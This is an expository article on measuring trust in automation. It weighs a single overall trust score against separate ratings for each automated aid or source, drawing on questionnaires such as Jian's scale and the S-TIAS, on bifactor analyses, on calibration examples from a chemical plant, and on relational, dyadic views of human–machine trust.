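# Trust in automation as one overall attitude or as trust in each particular source

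## What a trust score is about

Trust in automation is the attitude people take towards machines that do work they would otherwise do or check themselves. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, applied the word "automation" to any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Both autopilots and chatbots fit that description.

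Psychologists and engineers have measured this attitude since the 1980s, largely because people rely on machines both too much, which researchers call misuse, and too little, which they call disuse. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

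Researchers who study trust in automation usually collect one number per person, such as an answer from 1 to 7 to the question "How much do you trust the automation?" Critics argue that people trust or distrust particular sources rather than "the automation" as a whole. A source is a distinct component, agent, person or organisation whose output or action someone may depend on.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose an operator in a chemical plant works with three automated aids. One monitors pressure, one temperature and one flow, and each sounds an alarm when it detects a fault. All three work well for months, but then the temperature aid starts to fail.

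### An attitude between belief and action

Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person trusting it is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. The conditions matter because an operator who could check every reading instantly and effortlessly would not need to trust the automated aids.

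As an attitude, trust comes between beliefs and intentions in a sequence that Lee and See took from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the operator believes that the temperature aid has a good record, so she feels she can count on it, and this feeling is trust. She then intends to act on the aid's next alarm, and when it sounds she closes a valve.

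Many definitions describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. The definition behind one questionnaire, quoted in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), combines the two by describing trust as an attitude of being willing to be vulnerable to an automated system.

The last link in the chain is dependence, meaning any behaviour that makes use of automation. With alarms it takes the form of compliance, which is acting when the aid signals a problem, or reliance, which is not checking when the aid is silent. In principle the two should respond to different errors, since false alarms make alarms less believable and missed faults make silence less believable. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, tested this by varying the accuracy of alarms and of silence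 separately. People's response times and decision thresholds showed that compliance followed only the accuracy of alarms. Reliance followed the accuracy of both, although logically only the accuracy of silence should matter. Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, trace compliance to trust in signals and reliance to trust in their absence. If they are right, trust in even a single aid is trust in two things, its alarms and its silence.

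Lee and See warn against inferring trust directly from dependence. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. She may also use an aid she doubts because she is overloaded or doubts herself more.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that trust ratings and dependence on an aid did not change together. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials; for the rest, it fell from 100% to 50%. Ratings of the statement "I can trust the automated detection system", taken 31 times, stayed flat in both groups. Dependence, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, moved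 up in one group and down in the other. These changes were small, and only the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

Patton and Wickens's (2024) literature review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found a quite low average correlation between trust and dependence across people. In experiments that manipulated reliability, though, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Both results count against using either measure as a substitute for the other.

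Propensity to trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines before experience with a particular one. According to Lee and See, it matters most when a situation is ambiguous and matters less as experience accumulates. A high propensity to trust is not the same as gullibility. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

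### Objects and facets

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogues thirty measures of trust in three families. In questionnaires, people report their beliefs, attitudes or intentions. Behavioural measures track what people do with the automation, such as following its advice, double-checking it or taking over from it. Physiological measures record bodily reactions such as sweating, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, from which researchers infer trust.

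A trust measure has an object, which is whoever or whatever the question or behaviour is about. In a questionnaire, a single noun phrase can specify the object. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) took an existing six-item survey about an "AI system" and replaced that phrase with "GitHub Copilot", the name of a coding assistant. The items were otherwise the same, but their object changed from whatever each programmer took "AI system" to mean to one named product. Kohn and colleagues treat "To what degree do you trust [this automated system]?" as functionally similar to an older item about "the automatic controller of the steam pump". The two are similar for many purposes, but in a plant with several controllers, only the older item specifies which one is meant. When trust is measured through behaviour, the object is implied by what the person acts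 on, whereas a physiological sign such as a racing heart does not indicate an object.

The object of trust is easy to confuse with a facet, which is one aspect of trust in a single object. Lee and See avoid this confusion by separating what a person trusts from the information that supports the trust. The object can be anything from an institution to one mode of one controller. The supporting information concerns the automation's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it).

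A questionnaire can therefore be rich in facets and still have only one object. The ten items in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cover competence, honesty, good intentions and readiness to depend, and every one of them concerns "the AI system". If the plant operator rated "the automation" on ten such items, she would produce ten numbers, and none of them would be about the temperature aid. (The items on good intentions are a partial exception, and an awkward one. Agreeing that a system "was developed with good intentions" is at least partly a judgement of its developers, so an average over all ten items may quietly mix two objects.)

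Research on trust questionnaires has mostly focused on facets of trust. In *Measuring trust*, Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023) compared 46 questionnaires, containing 626 items, by mapping their words by meaning. Before the analysis, they deleted words such as "system", "product" and "technology" because they considered them frequent and of little use in distinguishing concepts of trust. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it also removed many of the words that identify what each item is about.

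### One question or three

Suppose the plant operator rates each aid from 1 to 7. The table shows invented ratings from before the temperature aid began to fail and two possible sets of ratings from afterwards.

| | Pressure aid | Temperature aid | Flow aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failures | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| After, if she blames mainly the failing aid | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4.7 |
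| After, if she comes to doubt all three | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |

The two outcomes call for different remedies. In one, she needs only a better temperature aid, while in the other she has begun to doubt two aids that work well. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, make the same distinction for a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver may lose trust in that subsystem alone (component-specific trust) or in the other subsystems as well (system-wide trust).

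If the only question were "How much do you trust the automation?", she might answer 5 in either case. That score would show that something had gone wrong, but not where. This assumes she averages her trust across the aids. She might instead rate only the worst aid, or the one that sounded last, and her answer wouldn't show which she had done.

The single answer also makes it hard to judge calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a source and how capable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. A 5 may look about right for a set of three aids when two work and one does not, but it is too low for the pressure and flow aids and far too high for the temperature aid.

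Three questions would separate the outcomes in the table, but they take longer and may prompt the operator to draw distinctions she would not otherwise make. She may also hold one attitude towards the whole panel, in which case the single question loses little. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own aid, and concluded that the participants formed one overall impression of reliability.

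### Four ways to be global

"Global" can mean several things, and arguments about global scores go astray when the meanings mix.

Some scores measure trust in automation in general, or in a whole class of it. Propensity scales do this, as does the scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), which has several dimensions but measures trust in generative AI as a class. Such a score is a poor guide to trust in any one machine. Lee and See, drawing on research into trust between people, report no reliable relationship between general and specific trust.

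A trust score can cover all the parts of one system, as when a plant operator gives a single answer about "the automation". That answer doesn't show how much the operator's trust differs between the system's functions, sub-functions and modes, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Much of the measurement literature deliberately leaves this out. Kohn and colleagues, for example, limit their review to single instances of automation and to automation that people view as a collective.

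A single trust score can combine several facets of trust. One questionnaire in Kohn and colleagues' catalogue has 25 items on five facets, from perceived reliability to personal attachment, and researchers often average all 25 into one figure. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that tracks trust while people work with an AI system, shows the drawback of combining facets. Its running estimate combined several factors, so the researchers could follow how trust changed but could not determine which factors people were responding to. The estimate also treated faults in participants' own prompts as the system's faults, so it merged two sources as well as several facets.

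Trust can change over time and between situations, but a questionnaire at the end of a session gives only an overall rating. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 drivers in a simulator "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times per drive. Trust dropped at once when the car began to swerve into the next lane, and it later recovered fully. A single rating after the recovery could have missed the drop. In the Chinese study, interviewees set different thresholds for trusting generative AI with news, education and work. Holthausen, in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, built a separate scale because existing measures were too general to isolate situational trust.

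A measure can be fine-grained in one of these respects and coarse in another. In Ebinger and colleagues' study, the eight answers per drive are each specific to a moment, but all of them are about "the system" as a whole. The dispute over sources concerns merging across machines and across parts, so "global trust" without qualification means one score that does not separate the sources it covers.

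### Source-specific is not yet dyadic

Source-specific trust is trust measured separately for each source, as with the operator's three ratings. Critics of global scores often want to say something stronger, that trust belongs to the pairing of this person with this source. That is dyadic trust: what remains after allowing for how trusting the person is and how trusted the source is in general. (Kohn and colleagues also write of an "operator-automation dyad", but they mean simply one operator supervising one or more automated agents.)

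The operator's rating of 2 for the temperature aid is source-specific. Whether any of it is dyadic depends on her colleagues' ratings. Suppose they use the same aids and are as trusting as she is overall. If they also give the temperature aid a 2 on average, her rating reflects a bad aid and nothing particular to her. If they give it a 5 on average, about three points of her distrust are particular to her and this aid, perhaps because she was on shift when it missed a fault.

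Separate ratings are therefore necessary for finding a dyadic part, but they do not isolate it. Using trust within a team as his example, Locke (2016) explains in *Social Relations Model* that several people must each rate several others before an analyst can split a rating into parts due to the person, the target and the pairing (the dyadic part). The analyst also needs repeated measurements to tell whether the three leftover points reflect her lasting attitude towards that aid or a careless mark on the scale.

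## The case for one overall trust score

Most researchers who have measured trust in automation have not tried to separate out the part specific to each pairing of person and machine. A single score suited them because they were studying one machine and had only a few minutes to spare in each session. Several of their reasons for using one are still good.

### One operator and one machine

The experiments that founded the field in the 1980s and 1990s typically gave one person one automated process to supervise. Muir, Lee and Moray, for example, had people run simulated plants and asked how much they trusted the automatic control. Operators supervised so little automation that the question of which source they trusted hardly came up.

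Lee and Moray's 1992 questionnaire had four questions, one each on the automation's predictability, its dependability, the operator's faith in it and her trust in it. Kohn and colleagues report that answers on predictability and dependability mirrored those on trust, and they suspect this is why many later researchers kept only the trust question. In 1994 Lee and Moray paired trust with self-confidence and predicted that an operator who trusts the machine more than herself will leave the work to it. This prediction needs only one trust score because the operator is choosing only between the machine and herself.

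Short measures also take little time. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments up to June 2021 and found that 12.6% measured trust with a single question and 12.0% with two. Every question interrupts the task, and tracking changes in trust requires asking repeatedly. In the chemical plant with three aids, asking one overall question every ten minutes requires 48 answers in an eight-hour shift, compared with 144 for one question per aid.

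One overall score would also make studies easier to compare. In about a third of the experiments in Razin and Feigh's sample, the experimenters used a questionnaire they had developed themselves, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other studies. If everyone asked the same few questions about "the system", a reader could compare trust in an autopilot with trust in a chatbot.

Many decisions also concern a system as a whole. Suppose a plant manager is deciding whether to install the whole panel of aids. She wants to know whether operators will accept it, so she should ask them about the panel as a whole.

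### What the questions name

The most popular published questionnaire is a list of 12 statements, usually cited from a 2000 journal article by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. About one in five of the experiments in Razin and Feigh's sample used it. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 technical report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, describes how they built the questionnaire.

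The researchers first had seven graduate students of linguistics or English judge which words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires had anything to do with trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust, which supplied more words. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people rated the similarity of every possible pair of the 30 words with the strongest ties, 435 pairs in all. The researchers used these ratings to group the words into clusters and wrote statements to match. "Assurance" and "confidence", for instance, became "I am confident in the system".

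None of these steps involved operating a machine. Jian and colleagues write that they developed the scale for a "non-directed feeling of trust in automated systems", as opposed to trust in a specific system that people had experienced. They thought this feeling could be a baseline for predicting trust in a particular system later. Yet under the scale's instructions, people report their impression of the system "while operating a machine". Researchers also usually hand out the scale after a block of trials or at the end of a task, so what "the system" refers to depends on the session.

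Two of Jian and colleagues' results support a single, widely usable score. The more closely people related a word to trust, the less they related it to distrust (correlation about −0.95), so one dimension seemed enough for both. Similarity ratings were also much the same whether people were thinking of trust in general, trust between people or trust in automated systems (rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89). Jian and colleagues inferred that people's concept of trust does not differ much between these relationships.

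That is a good argument for using one questionnaire everywhere, but it doesn't show that people trust every source equally.

The scale became popular well before anyone had tested it thoroughly. The HRI Scale Database, which rates trust questionnaires against a checklist, gives the original article only six of 13 points. The article doesn't define trust or include a test of reliability or validity, and it is unclear whether the researchers ever tried out the finished statements, since participants had rated single words. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. The skew is mainly a problem for someone who reads a 5 as "fairly high trust". If it is about the same for every machine, it cancels out when a researcher compares two machines.

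*Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* (2020) reprints the wording of many of these questionnaires, so it is easy to check what each one is about. The 25 items that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000 concern a computer system that helps someone make decisions. They cover its reliability, its technical competence, how understandable it is, and the user's faith in it and attachment to it. One item concerns the sense of loss the user would feel if the system became unavailable. These items fit a person with one decision aid, but a person with three would have to decide which of them was "the system" or answer for some blend.

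The items in propensity scales refer to a class of machines. One statement in a six-item scale by Merritt and colleagues is "My tendency to trust machines is high". The older complacency scale by Singh and colleagues has 20 items on attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines.

Körber's 19-item scale is harder to classify. The HRI Scale Database lists items on whether the system works reliably, whether "the developers are trustworthy", and whether one should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems. Körber puts several of these different objects of trust in separate subscales, but Kohn and colleagues note that researchers may also compute one score from all 19 items. An engineer who trusts the developers but not their product could then get the same total as a colleague with the opposite view.

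| Questionnaire | Items | What the items name |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | "the system", in every item |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | "the system", meaning a decision aid |
| Körber | 19 | the system, its developers and unfamiliar automated systems |
| Merritt and colleagues (propensity) | 6 | machines in general |
| Singh and colleagues (complacency) | 20 | everyday automated devices |

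Even the distinction between general and specific trust varies between questionnaires. Chien and colleagues measure "general" trust in automation with statements about a smartphone and "specific" trust with statements about GPS, although many people use GPS on their smartphones.

Such items are easy to make specific to a source. A questionnaire by Ross, who studied people working with several decision aids, includes the question "How much did you trust the decisions of Teammate A overall?" This question gives an overall score in that it doesn't split trust into facets, but it names a single source, so the researcher can ask it again about a Teammate B.

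Defining trust as something between two parties doesn't settle whether it is one overall attitude or specific to each source, either. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) reports the questionnaire's definition of trust as "a dyadic relation" in which one party accepts vulnerability to the other. One person's answers about one robot fit that definition, but they don't show how much of her trust is specific to that pairing.

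### Three items about one assistant

The best recent evidence for a short overall score comes from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), which first tested Jian's 12 items in two studies of 270 Americans each. Every participant read a short story about one AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In some versions the application had served the reader well, and in others it had served the reader badly or put sponsors' interests first. Trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large difference.

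McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three items and called the short form the S-TIAS. Respondents rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. The researchers tested the S-TIAS on two new samples, of 182 and 180 people, who all read about the phone-plan assistant. About half of each sample answered the three items and the rest answered all 12.

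| | Story with a trustworthy assistant | Story with an untrustworthy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Performance varied, 12 items | 5.05 | 3.45 |
| Performance varied, 3 items | 5.22 | 2.66 |
| Integrity varied, 12 items | 4.79 | 3.19 |
| Integrity varied, 3 items | 5.30 | 2.92 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, the short form separated the good assistant from the bad one at least as well as the full scale did. This held even when the bad assistant's fault was dishonesty, although none of the short form's three items mentions honesty.

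McGrath and colleagues found that the short form also predicted whether participants said they would follow the assistant's recommendation. Age, education, gender, propensity to trust people, propensity to trust machines and the version of the story together explained 63% of the variation in these intentions in one sample and 51% in the other. Adding the three-item trust score raised the figures to 85% and 88%.

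Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Motivation to interaction media*, found a similar result among 155 Beijing drivers. Trust in automation and how well two new in-car technologies met drivers' needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness together explained at least 66% of the variation in their intention to use the technologies. The needs did not predict intention equally strongly for both technologies, so Xie and colleagues argue for treating each technology separately when predicting use.

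These percentages probably make the trust score look better than it is. The same people rated their trust and their intentions in one sitting, and "I can trust the AI assistant" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues had also chosen the three items partly because they correlated well with intentions, though they confirmed the result in new samples. They call for tests against actual behaviour, which are needed because trust and dependence were only loosely related in Patton and Wickens's review.

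Each participant in these studies by McGrath and colleagues judged only one application. The results therefore support a short score for a single, named assistant, but they do not show what would happen if someone had two.

Even with one assistant, it can be unclear what people are trusting. In the dishonest version of the story, a comparison website called Cell Select lists sponsored phone plans first without telling the customer. Readers of this version rated the assistant more than two points lower on the short form. But the company behind the website, not the assistant, had presumably decided to take the sponsors' money. The questionnaire had no item that let readers blame Cell Select but not the assistant.

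The short form does weaken one of the old arguments for a global score, that rating each aid separately takes too many questions. Asking Jian's 12 items about each of three aids takes 36 answers, which few operators would put up with more than once. The short form has three items, so rating all three aids takes nine answers, fewer than the original scale needs for one aid.

### What a general factor proves

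A statistical argument for the single score rests on how people's answers correlate. Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct*, presented a questionnaire called TrustSix. It has five items on each of six dimensions, 30 in total: global trust, integrity, unbiasedness, perceived performance, vigilance and transparency. In the main study, 883 people answered questions about fictional systems in three short stories. One system detected skin cancer, one detected poisonous mushrooms and one drove a car.

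The researchers analysed the answers with a bifactor model, which assumes that every answer has three ingredients. For person *p* answering item *i* on facet *k*, it can be written as

$$x_{pi} = a_i G_p + b_i S_{pk} + e_{pi}$$

Here *x* is how far the answer lies above or below the average for that item, *G* is a general factor shared by all the items, *S* is a specific factor shared only by the items on one facet, and *e* is error. The weights *a* and *b* show how strongly the item depends on *G* and *S*, respectively. The *a* weights would be close to zero if the facets had nothing in common, and the *b* weights would be close to zero if trust had no separate facets.

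Wischnewski and colleagues found one general factor and five specific ones. Hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from the general factor, was between 0.75 and 0.80. Razin and Feigh recommend a minimum of 0.65 or 0.70, depending on how distinct the facets are. Total omega, which also counts the specific factors, was 0.97 to 0.98. So roughly a fifth of the variation in total scores came from the specific factors, and two or three per cent was error.

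A person's average across the facets of TrustSix mostly reflects one general factor, so a researcher who reports only that average loses little information. People who think the mushroom detector performs well, for example, also tend to think it unbiased. But every answer in the average concerns the same system, so the general factor isn't evidence that people who trust the mushroom detector also trust the car.

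The two claims would differ sharply in a plant where half the operators rated the temperature aid 6 and the flow aid 2 on every facet, while the other half did the opposite. For either aid alone, the facets would correlate perfectly, giving the strongest possible general factor. But the operators who trusted one aid most would trust the other least, and every operator's average across the two aids would be 4.

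Finding a general factor for each of several systems would not show that people have one overall trust, because the people who score high on it could differ from system to system. To show that, a study would need the same people to rate several systems, and those who rate one system higher would have to tend to rate the others higher too. Even then, some of the correlation might come from answering habits, such as ticking high numbers whatever the question.

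The long argument over whether Jian's scale has one factor or two has the same limitation, because either result describes the facets of trust in a single system. McGrath and colleagues, like others before them, found two related factors, one made up mainly of the trust items and the other mainly of the distrust items. They admit that the split may be an artefact of the distrust items being worded in the opposite direction.

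### Why the habit lasts

Kohn and colleagues reasonably limit their review to single instances of automation and automation viewed as a collective, but this limit obscures the question of what the objects of trust are. One of their examples is an operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles. They acknowledge that trust can also be studied in separate components, and refer readers to a 2013 paper by Geels-Blair and colleagues on this.

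A catalogue of thirty measures can't cover everything, but a researcher would still need to find out whether an operator views her vehicles as a collective, and her view may change during a shift. She might think of them as a fleet until one crashes. Kohn and colleagues also classify the measures by which part of the trust process each one captures, such as perceived ability, propensity or risk-taking. A newcomer studying three aids can use that scheme to choose which part to measure, but it offers little help in choosing whether to measure trust in each aid or in all three together.

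Razin and Feigh sort questionnaires in a similar way. They identified 62 and divided them about equally between those that treat trust as a single factor and those that split it into several. They hypothesize that all of these capture facets of "a common internal psychological model", and they reduce the many named dimensions to ten factors. The factors still cover trust in different people and things. Razin and Feigh list faith in persons, faith in institutions and faith in technology under general attitudes that people bring to a situation. In a factor model, these are further components of one trust.

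Their figures also weaken the claim that overall scores are comparable. Of the 62 questionnaires, 24% had no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24% had only Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well items agree with each other. Researchers had reported both reliability and validity, at least partially, for 54% of the questionnaires with several factors and 17% of those with one. A questionnaire with one factor need not cover several machines, so this is not direct evidence against global scores. It does mean that researchers have done the least checking on the simplest measures, which owe much of their appeal to comparability.

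In their text analysis, Alsaid and colleagues found that items about automation and items about online shopping were largely similar once words such as "website" and "robot" were removed. The finding resembles Jian and colleagues' result about words. People describe trust in a shop and trust in a robot with much the same vocabulary, but this doesn't establish one trust across objects, because it leaves open whether a given person trusts both. Alsaid and colleagues also warn that a questionnaire written for one domain may not suit the other.

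Researchers often adapt an existing scale to their study, which can change what the scale asks about. McGrath and colleagues replaced "the system" in Jian's items with "the AI assistant", and they treat the two versions as the same item. The change probably made the question clearer and did no harm in their study, but in a study with several systems it could turn a question about everything the operator uses into a question about one program.

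*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have used Jian's scale, warns that it is easy to "violate a validated survey measure by altering components". A changed noun is easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence stays the same. But it can change what the score measures, whereas dropping an item may make the score less precise. Researchers who adapt a scale should therefore print the exact wording they used.

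The newest work still focuses on facets of trust. Akyurt (2026) examined 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026 in *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, a master's-style survey. Akyurt recorded which scale each study used, whether it included every item and whether the researchers had adapted the items, then sorted 263 items into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. All four categories describe what people think of a system, and an item could fall into the same category whether it named a chatbot, a robot or a company.

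### If people do hold one attitude

Defenders of the global score can accept all of this and reply that people may hold only one attitude. The plant operator sees one panel. She may have learned to use all three aids in one training session, from one supplier, and may never have formed a separate opinion of each. Three questions would then measure the same attitude three times, with some noise each time, and the global score would be accurate as well as easier to collect. Keller and Rice's participants seem to have held a single attitude toward their two aids, and some other experiments have found that one aid's failures lower trust in aids that work well.

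This reply is a claim about people that could be true of only some panels. Testing it requires separate ratings, because a global score can't show whether trust differs between sources. If her ratings of the three aids stay together even after one of them fails, the researcher can go back to a single question without losing information. The case for a global score is therefore strongest where researchers have already measured trust in each source and found no difference.

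McGrath and colleagues' data suggest that a general attitude to machines might be enough to gauge trust in one of them while it works, but is a much poorer guide once it has failed. Among people who read about a system that had served them well, propensity to trust machines correlated with trust in that system at between 0.41 and 0.73. Among those who read about a system that had let them down, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.47. Each group had only about 45 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

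## The case for measuring trust in each source

If a person's general attitude to machines is a poor guide to her trust in one that has failed, a researcher studying that trust has to ask about that machine specifically. Lee and See give a reason to expect this. In their account, trust depends on the person who trusts (the trustor), whoever or whatever she trusts (the trustee) and her goal. The plant operator may trust the temperature aid to warn her of a slow drift but not of a sudden spike, although neither she nor the aid has changed. If she is asked only about "the automation", she has to decide which trustee and which goal her answer is about.

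Lee and See call the object of trust the "focus of trust" and classify it by its level of detail, from broad to narrow. An attitude with a narrow focus can still be lasting; a pilot, for example, might have distrusted one mode of one autopilot for twenty years.

### How a correct average can mislead

When functional specificity is low, a person's trust reflects the capability of a whole system rather than that of its separate functions and modes.

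Suppose each of the operator's three aids has sounded 100 alarms, and that her trust in an aid is simply the number of those alarms she expects to be correct. (Trust is more than an expectation, but this puts trust and capability on one scale.)

| | Pressure aid | Temperature aid | Flow aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 95 | 55 | 75 | 75 |
| Alarms she expects to be correct | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
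| Her error | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the averages, she is perfectly calibrated. In fact she distrusts the pressure aid and overtrusts the temperature aid, and the two errors cancel. If *T* is her trust in source *s*, *C* is that source's capability and there are *n* sources, her average error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}(T_s - C_s)$$

Averaging the absolute values of the errors keeps them from cancelling and gives 13.3 here, but it requires a separate *T* for each aid.

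The errors also affect how many false alarms the operator catches. Of the 300 alarms, 75 are false. Suppose she has time to double-check only 100. If she trusts the aids equally, she will spread her checks evenly and find about 25 of the false alarms. If she knew that the temperature aid was the weakest, she could check all of its alarms and find 45.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. Suppose half of the temperature aid's alarms came during steady running, when 90% were correct, and half during start-up, when only 20% were. An operator who has learned that its alarms are correct 55% of the time has the right overall figure, but she trusts the aid 35 points too little during steady running and 35 points too much during start-up.

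Lee and See conclude that high functional and temporal specificity make trust more likely to match the capability of the part in use at that moment. Specificity doesn't guarantee a match, since an operator could hold three very different opinions of the aids and rank them in the wrong order. Lee and See also distinguish specificity from resolution, which is how far trust moves when capability changes. An operator who expects 76, 74 and 75 correct alarms from the three aids has noticed which is best and which is worst, but has badly underestimated the gap. So similar ratings don't prove that she sees the panel as one thing.

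A researcher can also average separate ratings of each source later, but can't recover them from one overall score. If the operator's view of the whole panel also matters, the researcher can add one question about it.

### Trusting people and trusting a person

Psychologists who study trust between people also had to choose between measuring general trust and trust in particular people. In 1967 Julian Rotter described trust as a personality trait, an expectation about other people that someone generalises from many past experiences. A later version of his definition, quoted in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, concerns whether one can rely on the word or promise of "another individual or group". Lee and See report that people's scores on Rotter's questionnaire correlated at 0.56 with their scores seven months later, so it measures something fairly lasting.

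Scales that measure people's propensity to trust machines build on Rotter's approach. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) applies it to technology, but distinguishes a person's general propensity to trust from their attitude towards one specific trustee, and both from their willingness to rely on that trustee in a given situation.

Researchers who study couples need to know how much someone trusts one particular person. UBC Sauder's *Trust Inventory* describes a 40-item questionnaire that Couch, Adams and Jones published in 1996. Half the items concern people in general ("I tend to be accepting of others") and half concern a partner ("My partner makes me feel safe"). Someone could agree with the first statement and reject the second without contradicting herself. Lee and See relied on a 1997 study by Couch and Jones when they remarked that general and specific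 trust have no reliable relationship.

That finding may not carry over fully to machines. People choose their partners, presumably in part because they trust them, so even a wary person may trust her partner a great deal. This would weaken any link between general and specific trust, but operators seldom choose their aids. There is also evidence of some link with machines. In the 2024 study of 669 British adults, propensity to trust automated technology predicted technology-related outcomes better than propensity to trust people did. A general attitude can therefore be informative if it concerns the right class of things, as McGrath and colleagues' correlations for systems that worked well also suggest.

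The Trust Inventory also gives a reason to be cautious about dividing trust into separate scales. Its developers tried a third scale, for trust in a person's social network, but left it out of the final version because the results were mixed.

Workplace research offers a stronger test because it can show whether trust in different objects has different causes and effects. In *Toward the Differentiation of Trust in Supervisor and Trust in Organization*, Tan and Tan (2000) surveyed employees about their trust in each. Trust in a supervisor was tied more closely to the supervisor's ability, benevolence and integrity, and trust in the organisation to its perceived support and justice. Employees who trusted their supervisor reported more innovative behaviour, while those who trusted the organisation were more committed to it and less inclined to leave. A company worried about resignations would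 therefore learn more by asking employees whether they trust the organisation than whether they trust their supervisor.

Lee and See cite Tan and Tan's study as evidence that the two kinds of trust are distinct, but don't mention that it also found a positive correlation between them. Tan and Lim (2006), in *Trust in Co-Workers and Trust in Organization*, likewise found that trust in co-workers and trust in the organisation were related. In their data, trust in the organisation accounted for the link between trust in co-workers and employees' commitment and performance. Researchers can measure trust in each source without assuming that the sources are independent, and they need separate measures to find a connection like this one.

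Organisational researchers now routinely sort studies of trust by who or what is trusted. Fulmer and Gelfand reviewed work from 2000 to 2011 and grouped it by whether the trust was in another person, a team or an organisation.

### The pair as the unit of study

In 2021 Erin Chiou and John Lee, co-author of the 2004 review, proposed a relational view of trust in automation. Chiou and Jessica Lee develop it in a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They contrast it with an older view in which the operator is an information processor with limited capacity, and the way to improve her trust is to show her the right information at the right time. They accept that information matters, but they take the pair of person and machine, or dyad, as the smallest unit of analysis because some problems don't appear when researchers assess people and machines separately and then combine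 the results.

One such problem arises when a person and a machine make the same errors. Suppose the operator and the temperature aid each judge 80% of readings correctly. If they misjudge the same readings, calibrating her trust gains her nothing, because it makes no difference which of them she believes. If they misjudge different readings, knowing when to believe the aid is valuable. The same aid could therefore be useless to her as a second opinion but very useful to a colleague who makes different errors. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, quotes this argument from Chiou and John Lee's paper.

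The relational view also includes each party's goals. Its main tool is the "situation structure", usually a two-by-two table of the choices open to each party and the outcome of each combination. For example, an AI agent might be able to slow one production line to protect the rest of the plant, while an operator can accept or override its decision. If both want the same outcome, they only have to coordinate their timing. If the operator has a target to meet on that line, she must give something up, and her trust in the agent directly affects what she does. The National Academies committee points out that even when an AI system performs well, people may distrust it because it acts on wider information than they have. The same person could therefore trust two equally reliable agents differently.

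Chiou and Jessica Lee concede to critics that the view must be made testable. They propose to measure responsivity, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Their working criteria include whether the machine reports when it lacks the resources for a task and whether it puts shared goals ahead of one person's. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) describe a plan to turn this work into a trust instrument. They object that earlier research studied trust in only one direction and in a single context.

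So far, the relational view offers more reason to study particular pairings of person and machine than evidence about them. A study of one person with one machine examines a dyad, but it can't isolate the part of that person's trust that is specific to that pairing. The National Academies committee adopted the dyad as a simple unit of analysis but warned that it is too small for some purposes. Because reputation can spread trust or distrust through a network, the committee also recommended studying teams of three to eight, teams of teams and whole networks.

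### Changing the object changes the answer

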